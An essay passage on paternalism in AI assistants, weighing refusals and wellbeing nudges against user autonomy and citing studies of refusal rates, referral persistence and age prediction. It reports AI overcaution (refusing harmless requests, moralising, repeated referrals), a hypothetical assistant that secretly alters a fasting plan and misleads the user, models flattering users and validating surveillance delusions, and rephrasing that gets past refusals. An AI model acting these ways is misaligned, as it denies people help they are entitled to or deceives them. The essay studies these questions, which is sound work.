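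A model that discusses the landlord's unfair rule, accepts that it is unfair and still declines to help gives the rule priority over both its own judgment and the tenant's. That is a serious fault, but it isn't the one Shiffrin and Quong describe, because the model doesn't appear to think its judgment better than the tenant's. Teaching it to trust users about their own welfare wouldn't obviously fix that fault. Some concern for the user's own good may still play a part, though. In about 70% of the replies that withheld help, the sorting model also flagged a mention of some harm apart from breaking the rule, such as physical danger or legal exposure, which can fall on the user. The researchers think it flagged too many.

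The study is also relevant to whether users can find help elsewhere. People used to share advice about getting around bad rules in public forums. Pattison and colleagues argue that if people ask assistants instead, and the assistants refuse, this shared archive will stop growing and the next person who looks elsewhere will find less.

### Whose motive is it?

Perhaps nobody decided to refuse Ines. Some people at a developer write general rules, others judge sample replies, and training extends the resulting behavior to requests that none of them considered. Dworkin's third condition depends on what X believed, and it isn't clear who X is here.

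Cholbi compares paternalism with cruelty. We explain cruelty by describing someone who knowingly inflicts pain, but people can also be cruel by accident or through ignorance. Likewise, people can be paternalistic without noticing that they are treating someone as less competent. Staff who regard themselves as merely cautious could therefore be paternalistic towards Ines. Whether the model itself could be paternalistic depends on whether it has anything like a view of her competence, which is hard to establish. Testers can still learn something by varying the request. If the model explains the fast to a nurse who is writing a leaflet but refuses when Ines says she will do the fast herself, then it refuses because of the danger to Ines, wherever the concern about that danger originated.

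OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company cites its regard for human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the reason. If the arrangement works, a model that refuses to help Ines is applying a rule, and people can ask its writers what they were worried about.

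OpenAI's latest revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This should produce fewer overly literal replies. But it also means that more of the guesses about what Ines would want are made by the model during the conversation, where no staff member sees them.

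### What the published rules say

In the revised Spec, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The wording is close to Shiffrin's definition, though the passage is about guessing people's wishes in general, not specifically about refusals.

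The Spec's remedy is for the model to help people reflect. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and give them a chance to think again. It must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

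In Ines's case, the passage favours a warning over a refusal. But besides human agency, the Spec's five values include minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. That leaves open how far the limits protect people from their own choices. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email looks like one of the obvious examples, because few people would mind a word of caution before sending it. Ines's fast is more difficult because the thing she might regret is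 an injury. Constantin also reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the text is weak evidence of how they would answer her.

"Care", another of the five values, means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This is closer to Tronto's idea of competent care-giving than to a warm manner. Mowshowitz regrets that the revision played down kindness and love of humanity. This change may matter for other reasons, but a kinder tone would not make a protective refusal less paternalistic.

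Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. Under written rules, a user who is refused help can look for the rule and dispute it. A character-based approach can suit the individual user better, but it depends heavily on how well the model weighs that user's autonomy against their wellbeing in a single conversation.

### Four replies to Ines

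The flat refusal at least lets Ines know that she hasn't had an answer, so she can look for one elsewhere. If the company refused because it doubted that she could decide sensibly, the refusal was paternalistic on Shiffrin's and Quong's accounts. On Dworkin's account, the fewer other sources she has, the more clearly paternalistic the refusal is. Refusing also does little to keep her safe if she goes ahead anyway.

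A second assistant explains who should not attempt a fast like this and advises doing it only under a doctor's supervision. It then tells her how people prepare, what symptoms should make her stop and how to start eating again. This is hardly paternalistic on any of the accounts, because giving someone reasons leaves the decision with her. Mill, whom Cholbi cites on this point, allowed people to reason with others and even to entreat them for their own good. The assistant could still be condescending if it repeated the warning in every paragraph after she had acknowledged it.

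A third assistant first asks Ines a question, perhaps whether she takes any medication or has ever had an eating disorder. A good nurse would ask the same, because the right advice depends on the answer. If Ines would rather not say, and the assistant gives her general guidance and explains what it can't judge, the question was part of competent help. If it won't continue until she answers, it has imposed a condition, which Dworkin lists among the clear cases of interference. This could still be soft paternalism if the assistant helps her once she shows that she understands the risk, but continuing to ask until she gives up would be hard paternalism.

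The fourth assistant gives Ines a plan that adds a small meal each evening, and presents it as the usual way to do a five-day fast. This helps her more than a refusal would, and she may well be safer. But she hasn't consented to the change, because she doesn't know about it. The assistant has also misled her, which is interference even on a narrow reading, and left her with no reason to look further. Cholbi finds it more objectionable to encourage a friend's thrift by disabling the pop-up advertisements on their computer than by insisting on no birthday presents, even though the aim is the same. The assistant could instead say openly that it will describe only a modified fast, and explain why. Hiding the change conflicts with the Spec's requirement that models be truthful about what they know and do. It is also hard to detect from outside, and a tester who counted only refusals would record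 it as help.

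## What happens to people who are refused for their own good?

Philosophers can debate whether an assistant wrongs Ines by refusing to help with her fast, even if they don't know how the refusal affects her. Researchers have mostly studied how often models refuse and how they word their refusals, and few have asked the people who were refused how it affected them.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines users' experiences of refusal. It draws on a survey of 32 people who use AI assistants for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, and on follow-up interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals. The study defined a refusal as any reply that didn't engage with the request in the way the user expected from the context, including replies that steered towards another topic. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed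 had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

Both groups in the survey also rated written scenarios on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant neither harmful nor helpful. Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, but ratings varied widely within each group. The researchers built the scenarios from incidents in the news and on Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, so the ratings may make refusals look worse than they usually are.

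The interviews are more informative. One man was chatting with an assistant about how a single drink now tired him out, unlike when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could call one. A disabled woman talked to a chatbot when she was alone, to save her energy for the times she could be with people. She felt shame when it told her that she was bringing up something inappropriate. Another woman was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the system said it couldn't break curses for her. She blamed "Western normative frameworks", so her complaint was as much about imposed standards as about refusal.

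Users disagreed about the referrals that came with many refusals. One man, who lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry at first but later thought ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. The disabled woman was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and a call can bring police to the door. Suggestions to take a walk outside upset her further. She also preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she at least knew what was happening.

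### Why the professionals still preferred referral

The professionals had seen the users' complaints and mostly favoured referral anyway. They cited their duty to do no harm and said nobody can predict how a distressed person will read an assistant's reply. One pointed out that a clinician in the room can observe a person's mood, which an assistant can't. Another conceded that a bare crisis number could feel to a user as if the AI were "hanging up on them". A third reasoned that the user might misread any reply, so the assistant should default to the one leading to a human.

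This is a reasonable way to choose under uncertainty, but it assumes that the person will get help from the referral. The professionals also said they do much more than refer people in their own work. They ask why someone is making a request, judge how serious a suicidal plan is, and try to rebuild trust after calling for emergency help against a client's wishes. One suggested that an assistant could at least ask which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use.

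Chatbots rarely ask users why they don't want outside help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help each time it was recommended, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation the first time the user declined, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it through all ten refusals. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. That question would have brought out the disabled woman's fear of the police.

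Most of these chatbots offered to keep talking, so the abrupt endings the interviewees described may have become less common in this setting. But the chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Nepal and colleagues point out that suicide-prevention training for laypeople aims to do the opposite, by connecting the person with help. They leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, though they find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one "no thanks".

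### Refusing people who mention an eating disorder

If a company refuses Ines to protect people with eating disorders, it matters how well a refusal serves those people. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) built 11,712 prompts and sent them to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt paired a statement about the user, such as "I want to eat well" or "I have anorexia", with a request, such as "Can I eat butter?" or one for a day's meal plan of no more than 1,000 calories. A rule-based program classed 64.3% of the replies as total refusals.

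That figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts, about 93% of which named an eating disorder. On the rest, Qwen never refused outright, Gemma did so 4% of the time and Llama 5%. The figure also averages over models that differed widely. When the user disclosed a disorder or gave a misleading context but made an ordinary request, Gemma refused 94% of the time and the other two about 46%. So the figure doesn't measure how often people with eating disorders are refused in practice, let alone how often everyone else is.

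We also can't separate the justified refusals from the mistaken ones. Pucci and colleagues labelled about 6% of the prompts as false disclosures, in which the user claims to be a doctor, cites a doctor's approval or asks on behalf of a friend. Clinicians had told them that patients may mislead a model in this way to get advice they shouldn't have, and refusing such a patient may well be right. But the model has only the words "my friend is suffering from bulimia" to go on, and a worried friend would type the same thing.

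The researchers also conclude that claiming professional authority makes Qwen more compliant. It refused only 6% of the doctor prompts, compared with 52% of those without a false disclosure. But the doctor prompts were requests for meal plans and food recommendations, and Qwen refused just 4% of such requests overall, so the claim to be a doctor may have made little difference.

One of the co-authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, rated the safety of 268 replies. All 60 total refusals passed, compared with 93 of the 208 replies that gave advice. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave or reinforced food guidance that could sustain disordered eating, so a total refusal was almost certain to pass. The low pass rate among replies that gave advice is worrying, particularly because some of the unsafe ones began by recommending a specialist and then supplied a diet anyway.

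Even a question about butter can call for clinical caution, because someone with an eating disorder may be seeking permission to eat, and the clinician warns that giving it can keep the disorder going. But a person with anorexia who asks what to eat today may be trying to eat. Experts the researchers consulted doubted that sending isolated people to a factsheet would be enough, and suggested that a model might pause and ask a reflective question.

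### How models word their concern

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the language of refusals. They gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another model to classify the replies. One category, "solidarity / empathy", covers replies that express concern for the user's feelings or welfare, and replies that treat the user as vulnerable and suggest support. Models often phrase this concern as a conditional. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and added that if the user was having thoughts about harming others, they should speak to a mental health professional.

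Li and colleagues think a sentence like this can hurt as much as a rebuke, because it treats the request as a sign of illness. Caring words are also poor evidence that a refusal is meant to protect the person asking, since this one protected the potential victim.

Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most concern, yet around 40% of them also described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people who may already feel ashamed. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models compared, apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from early-2024 models but only 0–4% of those from early-2026 models. Li and colleagues didn't test how users react to any of this, but the users Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted refusals to mention the system's limits without implying that the user had done something wrong. In the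 taxonomy study, 70% of refusals gave ethical reasons and 1% cited a lack of capability. The requests in that study were much worse than the interviewees' conversations, so some of the moral language was deserved.

Refusals can be worded better, at least by some measures. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) give each reply four parts: a warm but clear refusal, a short self-help or calming step, a referral, and a supportive closing. They instructed Qwen 3.5 27B to refuse this way and tested it on 500 prompts about suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. The average score, given by a second model, rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100.

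Two of the four scoring criteria were whether the reply refused and whether it referred the user elsewhere, so a reply could gain points for doing what some interviewees found dismissive. The share of replies with a referral rose from 65% to 95%. The replies also became more relevant to what the user had written, which is closer to what those interviewees wanted.

The instructions made the model refuse more safe requests outside the cases they were written for. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that look dangerous, it refused 13.2% without any instructions and 24.0% with the PsychoSafe ones. Barmina and colleagues also trained a version of the model on their sample refusals. This version refused fewer of the safe XSTest requests, but in PsychoSafe's own subject areas it tended to give a crisis script, even for some factual questions. It sometimes mistook a victim or witness for someone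 planning an attack. The researchers measured the quality of the text and say they have no evidence about what happens to users.

### Giving way to a distressed user

An assistant can also let a distressed person down by helping. For *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) wrote a short conversation in which the user says that today felt like dying, and then that people treat a thirty-year-old as past their prime. The user then asks for one of three things: a luxury item that would impress people, a way to meet someone famous, or a way to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times on each of three models. The wording never varied, so the 900 sessions test only three conversations.

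Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the requested help in all 300 of its sessions. GPT 5.4 gave it in 274 and Grok 4.1 in 296, usually while telling the user that what they wanted wouldn't solve the problem. Lee's "adaptive capitulation" is one form of this, in which the model agrees that the world has treated the user unfairly, then uses that sympathy to lead into the help it had seemed to advise against.

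The weight-loss version makes the best case for calling this a failure. Grok provided a calorie calculation, a meal plan and the costs of drugs and surgery, and told the user that people "look down on excuses, not scales". It was agreeing with someone who already believed that being thinner would end other people's contempt, which is worrying given the eating-disorder ratings.

The handbag case is different because adults may buy themselves something expensive after a horrible day. A model that says a bag won't earn anyone's respect and then recommends a few has arguably warned the user and rightly left the decision to them. Lee treats the request as displaced distress, but there was no real user who could confirm this. Lee acknowledges that Claude's approach has the opposite fault of treating the user's goal as entirely illegitimate. In the handbag sessions, Claude asked roughly four questions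 per reply, and sometimes seven, but gave no shopping advice. Lee proposes that assistants add one small remark that leaves room for another view of the problem without disputing what the user wants, but nobody has yet tested whether this works.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Measured rates of needless refusal vary widely with the requests researchers choose. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reports results from August 2026 on several public collections of prompts that look unsafe but aren't. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses 12 benign biology research prompts, each given five times to every model.

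| Harmless requests | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Several leading models | 0.4–2.8% refused |
| FalseReject | Several leading models | 15.2–45.2% refused |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% refused by the model, 17.4% blocked by a company filter |
| Benign biology prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% refused |
| Benign biology prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% refused |

The low XSTest figures offer little reassurance because the test is old and leading models have nearly mastered it. The biology refusals presumably come from fear of weapons, so they are weak evidence about refusals meant to protect the user. The filter still matters because, as Jordan notes, nothing a user adds to the conversation will lift its block, whereas she can explain herself to a model that has refused.

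Rephrasing a refused request often works with the models themselves. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models no longer refused 263 of them. Ines might therefore learn a good deal by asking what happens to the body during a five-day fast, if she thinks to ask that way. None of these collections separates out refusals made for the user's own good, so nobody knows how often a healthy adult in her position would meet one.

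### What has been shown

The best-established harm is that models refuse harmless requests, leaving users without the help they asked for. It is also well established that many refusals moralise, and that assistants urging someone to seek help hardly ever ask what stands in the way. Both findings describe the text of responses and do not show whether it hurts people.

The evidence for shame, anger and the feeling of abandonment is what users report. Self-reports are the right kind of evidence here, because only the users know how a refusal felt, but six volunteers can't show how common such feelings are. Their reports are much weaker evidence of what happened next. One woman switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her, and one man said he still felt that nobody could help him. None of these researchers followed people over time to find out whether a refusal made them worse, put them off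 seeking care or led them to poorer advice.

The benefits of refusing are just as uncertain. None of the studies shows that a referral got anyone to a doctor or that a refusal prevented an injury. Research on search engines gives some reason to doubt that people follow referrals. According to Nepal and colleagues, only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching about suicide go on to call it.

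## Do wellbeing prompts respect the user's judgment?

An assistant can try to look after users without refusing their requests. It may suggest a break, recommend a therapist, ask whether a plan fits the user's values, or point out that it is a machine. Users don't ask for these wellbeing prompts but can usually ignore them, so they look more respectful than refusals.

The best-known defence of this kind of influence is *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They imagine a cafeteria manager who knows that people take more of whatever is at eye level. She can put the fruit there and the cake further back. They call this a nudge because it predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or making it much more expensive, and anyone can easily avoid it. They call the wider policy "libertarian paternalism". It is libertarian because every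 option stays available, and paternalist because the planner wants people to end up better off, "as judged by themselves". That phrase limits the planner to ends people already have, which makes this a weak paternalism in Gerald Dworkin's sense. It may not even meet his definition of paternalism, since moving the cake hardly interferes with anyone's liberty.

Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, so she can't avoid influencing what people choose. A developer likewise can't avoid setting some defaults, such as how long an assistant's answers are when nobody has specified a length. But a developer can leave out a break reminder, so the reminder needs its own justification.

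### Speaking, remembering and adapting

A diner can walk past the fruit in a cafeteria without explaining why, but when an assistant asks whether it is time to stop, the user has to answer or pointedly ignore the question. Repeated asking becomes a form of pressure, even though the user still has every option. Assistants can also be persuasive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their wellbeing did not improve.

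An assistant's memory makes it harder to say what "as judged by themselves" means. Suppose a man tells an assistant in January that he wants to drink less, and in June asks it for a cocktail recipe. He may be slipping, or he may have decided that a drink at the weekend is fine. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest that an assistant's memory could give long-term projects and reflective values priority over impulsive requests, acting as a curator of the user's flourishing. This might help him if he is slipping, but it would hold him to a goal he no longer has if he has changed his mind.

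Personalizing a prompt makes its influence harder to inspect. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same shelf and can complain about it, but a prompt built from guesses about one person may be seen only by that person. For *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Dawn that watched 12 people's computer use for at least four days and inferred their motives. In one example, a user writing a project report seemed to switch between platforms when the work felt uncertain. Dawn proposed splitting the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, while a comparison system proposed an outline.

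Participants rated Dawn's proposals as significantly better at meeting their underlying needs and just as useful in the moment, so people can welcome prompts based on inference. But one participant found Dawn's interpretations "dramatized", and Zhao and colleagues list paternalism among the risks and suggest letting users edit the proposals. That seems essential, because participants could see and judge each proposal, and they would lose that protection if an agent rearranged their afternoon without asking.

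### Break reminders and the laws that require them

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would show gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminder included a question about whether it was a good time to pause and a button to keep chatting. This is close to a textbook nudge, although the user may not have said that long sessions are a problem.

Some governments now require such messages. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. By default, these reminders must appear at least every three hours (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have reminded users of every age that the chatbot wasn't human.

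California's final companion chatbot law requires operators to tell adults they are talking to an AI only where a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. It suggests that cautious companies may want to disclose anyway, because users can bring civil claims. Some adults may therefore see a message that looks like concern for them but mostly protects the company.

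China's rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, go further. They cover services that imitate a human personality and sustain an emotional interaction, but exclude task-oriented tools such as work assistants. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, providers must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and must prominently warn users who show signs of overdependence. Providers must also tell every user that they are talking to AI. The same rules encourage companionship services for older people, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), so regulators are promoting products while trying to stop people from depending on them.

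The first effects in China went well beyond nudging. As the rules came into force, the two largest AI platforms, Doubao and Qwen, gave about ten days' notice and then closed the custom personas that users had built. Some users had modelled theirs on dead relatives or partners. Just Security attributes the closures to companies complying bluntly with a rule whose scope was unclear. Unlike a reminder, the closures left these users no choice about whether to go on talking to their personas.

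Reminders that the speaker is an AI have a good soft-paternalist rationale, since people can't make an informed choice about a conversation if they are wrong about who they are talking to. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes a scholar, Liu Xiaochun, who wants such reminders when users begin to confuse virtual and real relationships. But attachment doesn't always involve that mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that the vast majority of users who had grown attached to Claude were attached to the AI system itself, and a smaller share to a character they had invented. Many of these people presumably knew what they were talking to, so they would learn nothing from a reminder and might feel foolish for getting one.

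A good trial of reminders would show them to a random subset of users and measure more than session length. If those users log off sooner, the reminders may have helped them get to bed when they had hoped to, or may have put them off a conversation that was helping. Researchers would have to ask participants beforehand what they wanted from their time with the assistant, and ask again some weeks later whether they got it. Sharma and colleagues propose studying periodic check-ins, like those between friends, and call for randomised trials, but they have not tested check-ins themselves.

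### Handing decisions back

In the same August 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help users think through a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than simply answer it. This can be paternalistic even though it seems to leave the judgment to the user, because a user who wanted an answer instead gets something the company thought was better for them.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured this habit and five others that they think support human agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their future through their actions. They used one model to write and filter simulated user messages, kept 500 for each habit, and sent them to 25 models. They used another model to score each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

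| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
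| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall. They had the highest average of any developer (59.5%) on deferring important decisions to the user, but the lowest (25.1%) on avoiding value manipulation, such as steering the user away from an unusual value. xAI's models showed nearly the reverse pattern, averaging 17.8% on the first measure and 52.0% on the second.

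The second of these behaviours is closer to what Thaler and Sunstein ruled out, because it concerns the user's ends. But the tests used deliberately odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, to keep political disputes and safety filters from affecting the results, so we can't infer from them how a model would treat someone who puts family duty ahead of a salary.

The marking seems reasonable. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, the marking model agreed with their average rating better than individual raters agreed with one another (0.58 against 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Deciding what deserves a high mark is the bigger difficulty. In the tests of important decisions, the simulated user gives a reason for the model to choose for them, such as stress, and says they will act on the reply. Models lose marks if they make the choice. Sturgeon and colleagues assume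 that people shouldn't rely on current models for such decisions in a single exchange. That may be sound advice, but marking replies this way overrules what the user asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

### What users approve of and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. They had Claude models rate how far each conversation could lead to any of these outcomes. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

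Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software. The ratings are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The ratings also mostly measure what a conversation could lead to, because researchers seldom see what the user does next.

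Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written, then came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average in conversations where users had already acted against their values, often with signs of regret.

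This is the best evidence in favour of some wellbeing prompts. A developer that relies on the ratings users give at the time could train an assistant to write every message for a man who will later wish he had used his own words. If the assistant first asked him what he wants to tell his sister, it might spare him that regret, and he could still have the draft. But companies could also use the same evidence to justify a good deal of interference, because any of them can now answer a complaint by claiming that the user will be grateful later. Sharma and colleagues don't go that far. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant which substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions.

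The conversations also show when advice to see a professional would have been welcome, or at least justified. In one group, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". It rarely or inconsistently recommended professional help. Suggesting that these users talk to a doctor would have given them a chance to check their beliefs before acting on them. Such a suggestion would have responded to something in the conversation, unlike the generic referrals that often follow a refusal. For people in acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

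### Designing for flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to go beyond correcting such failures. They argue that safety rules set out what a system must not do, and that a system can obey them all and still flatter people or make them dependent. Satisfying preferences doesn't solve this, since people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that developers aim directly at flourishing when they choose training data, write tests and design memory.

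Laukkonen and colleagues use the term "scaffolded autonomy" for an arrangement in which the assistant acts like a doctor or lawyer. Clients want these professionals to do more than follow instructions, but they keep the final choice. The comparison works well for a user who has asked for guidance, as a patient does when she goes to the doctor about her health, but less well for one who opened a general assistant to fix a spreadsheet.

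Laukkonen and colleagues warn that their own programme "risks morphing into paternalism" if developers hide their values in a system and justify its nudges as benevolent. They therefore distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that someone else sets for them, and they accept that some people will want an assistant that just follows instructions. They also cite Sunstein's argument against "silent paternalism" in government specifications for AI. They leave open who may define flourishing, listing individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as possibilities, but they prefer many centres of oversight so that no single laboratory decides for everyone.

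Letting users choose their own goals answers much of the worry about who defines flourishing. It doesn't settle whether the assistant should provide the cocktail recipe, because the man did authorise help with drinking less. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that models should, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals. The assistant could reasonably mention what he said in January. If he still wants the recipe, withholding it would disregard his current judgment in favour of his earlier one.

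### A test for prompts

A wellbeing prompt respects the user's judgment if it meets four conditions:

1. It serves an end the user holds, because the user has stated that end or confirmed the assistant's guess about it.
2. It is open about itself, so the user can tell what it is for and whether it draws on memory or inference.
3. The user can switch it off without losing the rest of the service.
4. It stops when the user declines.

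The first condition rules out strong paternalism, which means disputing the user's goals. Openness matters because nobody can decline a prompt they haven't noticed. The last two conditions overlap but are distinct, since a user may want reminders in general and still need to be left alone tonight. The test applies to ordinary conversations, not to those in which someone discloses suicidal thoughts.

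Suppose Emil, whose daughter cancelled the family's Sunday lunches, starts spending his Sundays with a companion app in a country with China's rules. After two hours, a message suggests a break. The message is transparent, and he can dismiss it and keep talking. But he has never said he wants to talk less, and he presumably can't turn off a reminder that the law requires for users of all ages, so the prompt fails two of the conditions.

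The wrong is small, though, because the timer treats everyone alike and implies nothing about Emil. A warning that he had become too dependent would be harder to dismiss, because it would be a judgment about him, perhaps based on little more than his hours of use. Emil misses eating with other people. If the app asked whether he would like to see his relatives again and he said yes, later prompts about inviting them would serve a goal of his own.

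Suppose the woman in Lagos had not yet decided about Toronto and asked the assistant to choose for her. The assistant asks which decision she would find harder to live with in ten years. This prompt is respectful because she wants to choose well and the purpose of the question is plain. She answers, then explains that she has been thinking about this for weeks and would like a straight opinion. If the assistant gives one based on what she has told it, and is frank about how little it knows, it respects her judgment, including her judgment that she needs advice. If it answers with another question about her values, it has started to control the conversation for her own good. HumanAgencyBench would probably score the question higher than the opinion, because its tests of important decisions reward a model for resisting this kind of plea.

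## What happens when an assistant guesses that a user is a child?

Some of the conditions that make a wellbeing prompt respectful towards an adult, such as being able to switch it off, seem out of place with a young child. A parent who tells a nine-year-old to put the tablet away doesn't have to stop when the child says no. But an assistant can't see who is typing, so OpenAI uses a statistical model to guess which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, and gives those accounts a more restricted service meant for teenagers. The model is sometimes wrong, so some adults get the restricted service and some teenagers don't.

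### Children, older teenagers and rights

Most people accept paternalism towards children because children often don't understand what they are choosing. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism in general, applied his principle of liberty only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". Stopping a six-year-old from swimming in a fast river is soft paternalism at most, since the child can't make an informed choice about the risk of drowning. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave another reason in 1980, arguing that a child has a right to an open future because the adult she will become has an interest in options that the child or her parents could close off now.

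Both reasons weaken as children get older. Research by the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and others suggests that by about 16 people reason roughly as well as adults when they are calm and have time, though their self-control in heated moments or among friends keeps developing for years. A 17-year-old may be as good as a 25-year-old at weighing up a medical question but worse at refusing a dare. English law allows for this in medical care, where since the Gillick ruling of 1985 a child under 16 can consent to treatment, including contraception, if they understand it well enough. The test depends on the child and the decision rather than on a fixed age.

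The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to protection, but also rights to privacy, to seek information, and to have their views taken into account according to their age and maturity. It binds states, not companies, and the United States has never ratified it. But if a teenager is owed information and a say, a company can't assume that the most restrictive service serves her best. Tronto's account of care supports a similar conclusion, because a 15-year-old is also a care receiver.

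### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. The prediction can override a stated date of birth. This makes sense because children often lie about their age, but it also means that an honest adult can't establish her age by stating it. When the system is unsure, OpenAI gives the user the teenage version of the service.

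A flagged account stays open and has no advertisements. It mainly loses access to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. OpenAI justifies these limits with research on how teenagers differ from adults in perceiving risk, controlling impulses, responding to peers and managing emotions. Those differences are a good reason for caution about a viral challenge but a weaker one for withholding facts from a 17-year-old who has been thinking about a decision for a week.

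Ines, the adult who wanted to fast for five days, might be 24 and use a new account late at night to revise for exams. If the system took her for a schoolgirl, her question would come close to the category of unhealthy dieting, and she would probably get a more guarded answer than before. That answer might be right for a 14-year-old girl who asked the same thing.

When a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teenage service, she receives an email and a prompt to verify her age through an outside company called Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only her date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

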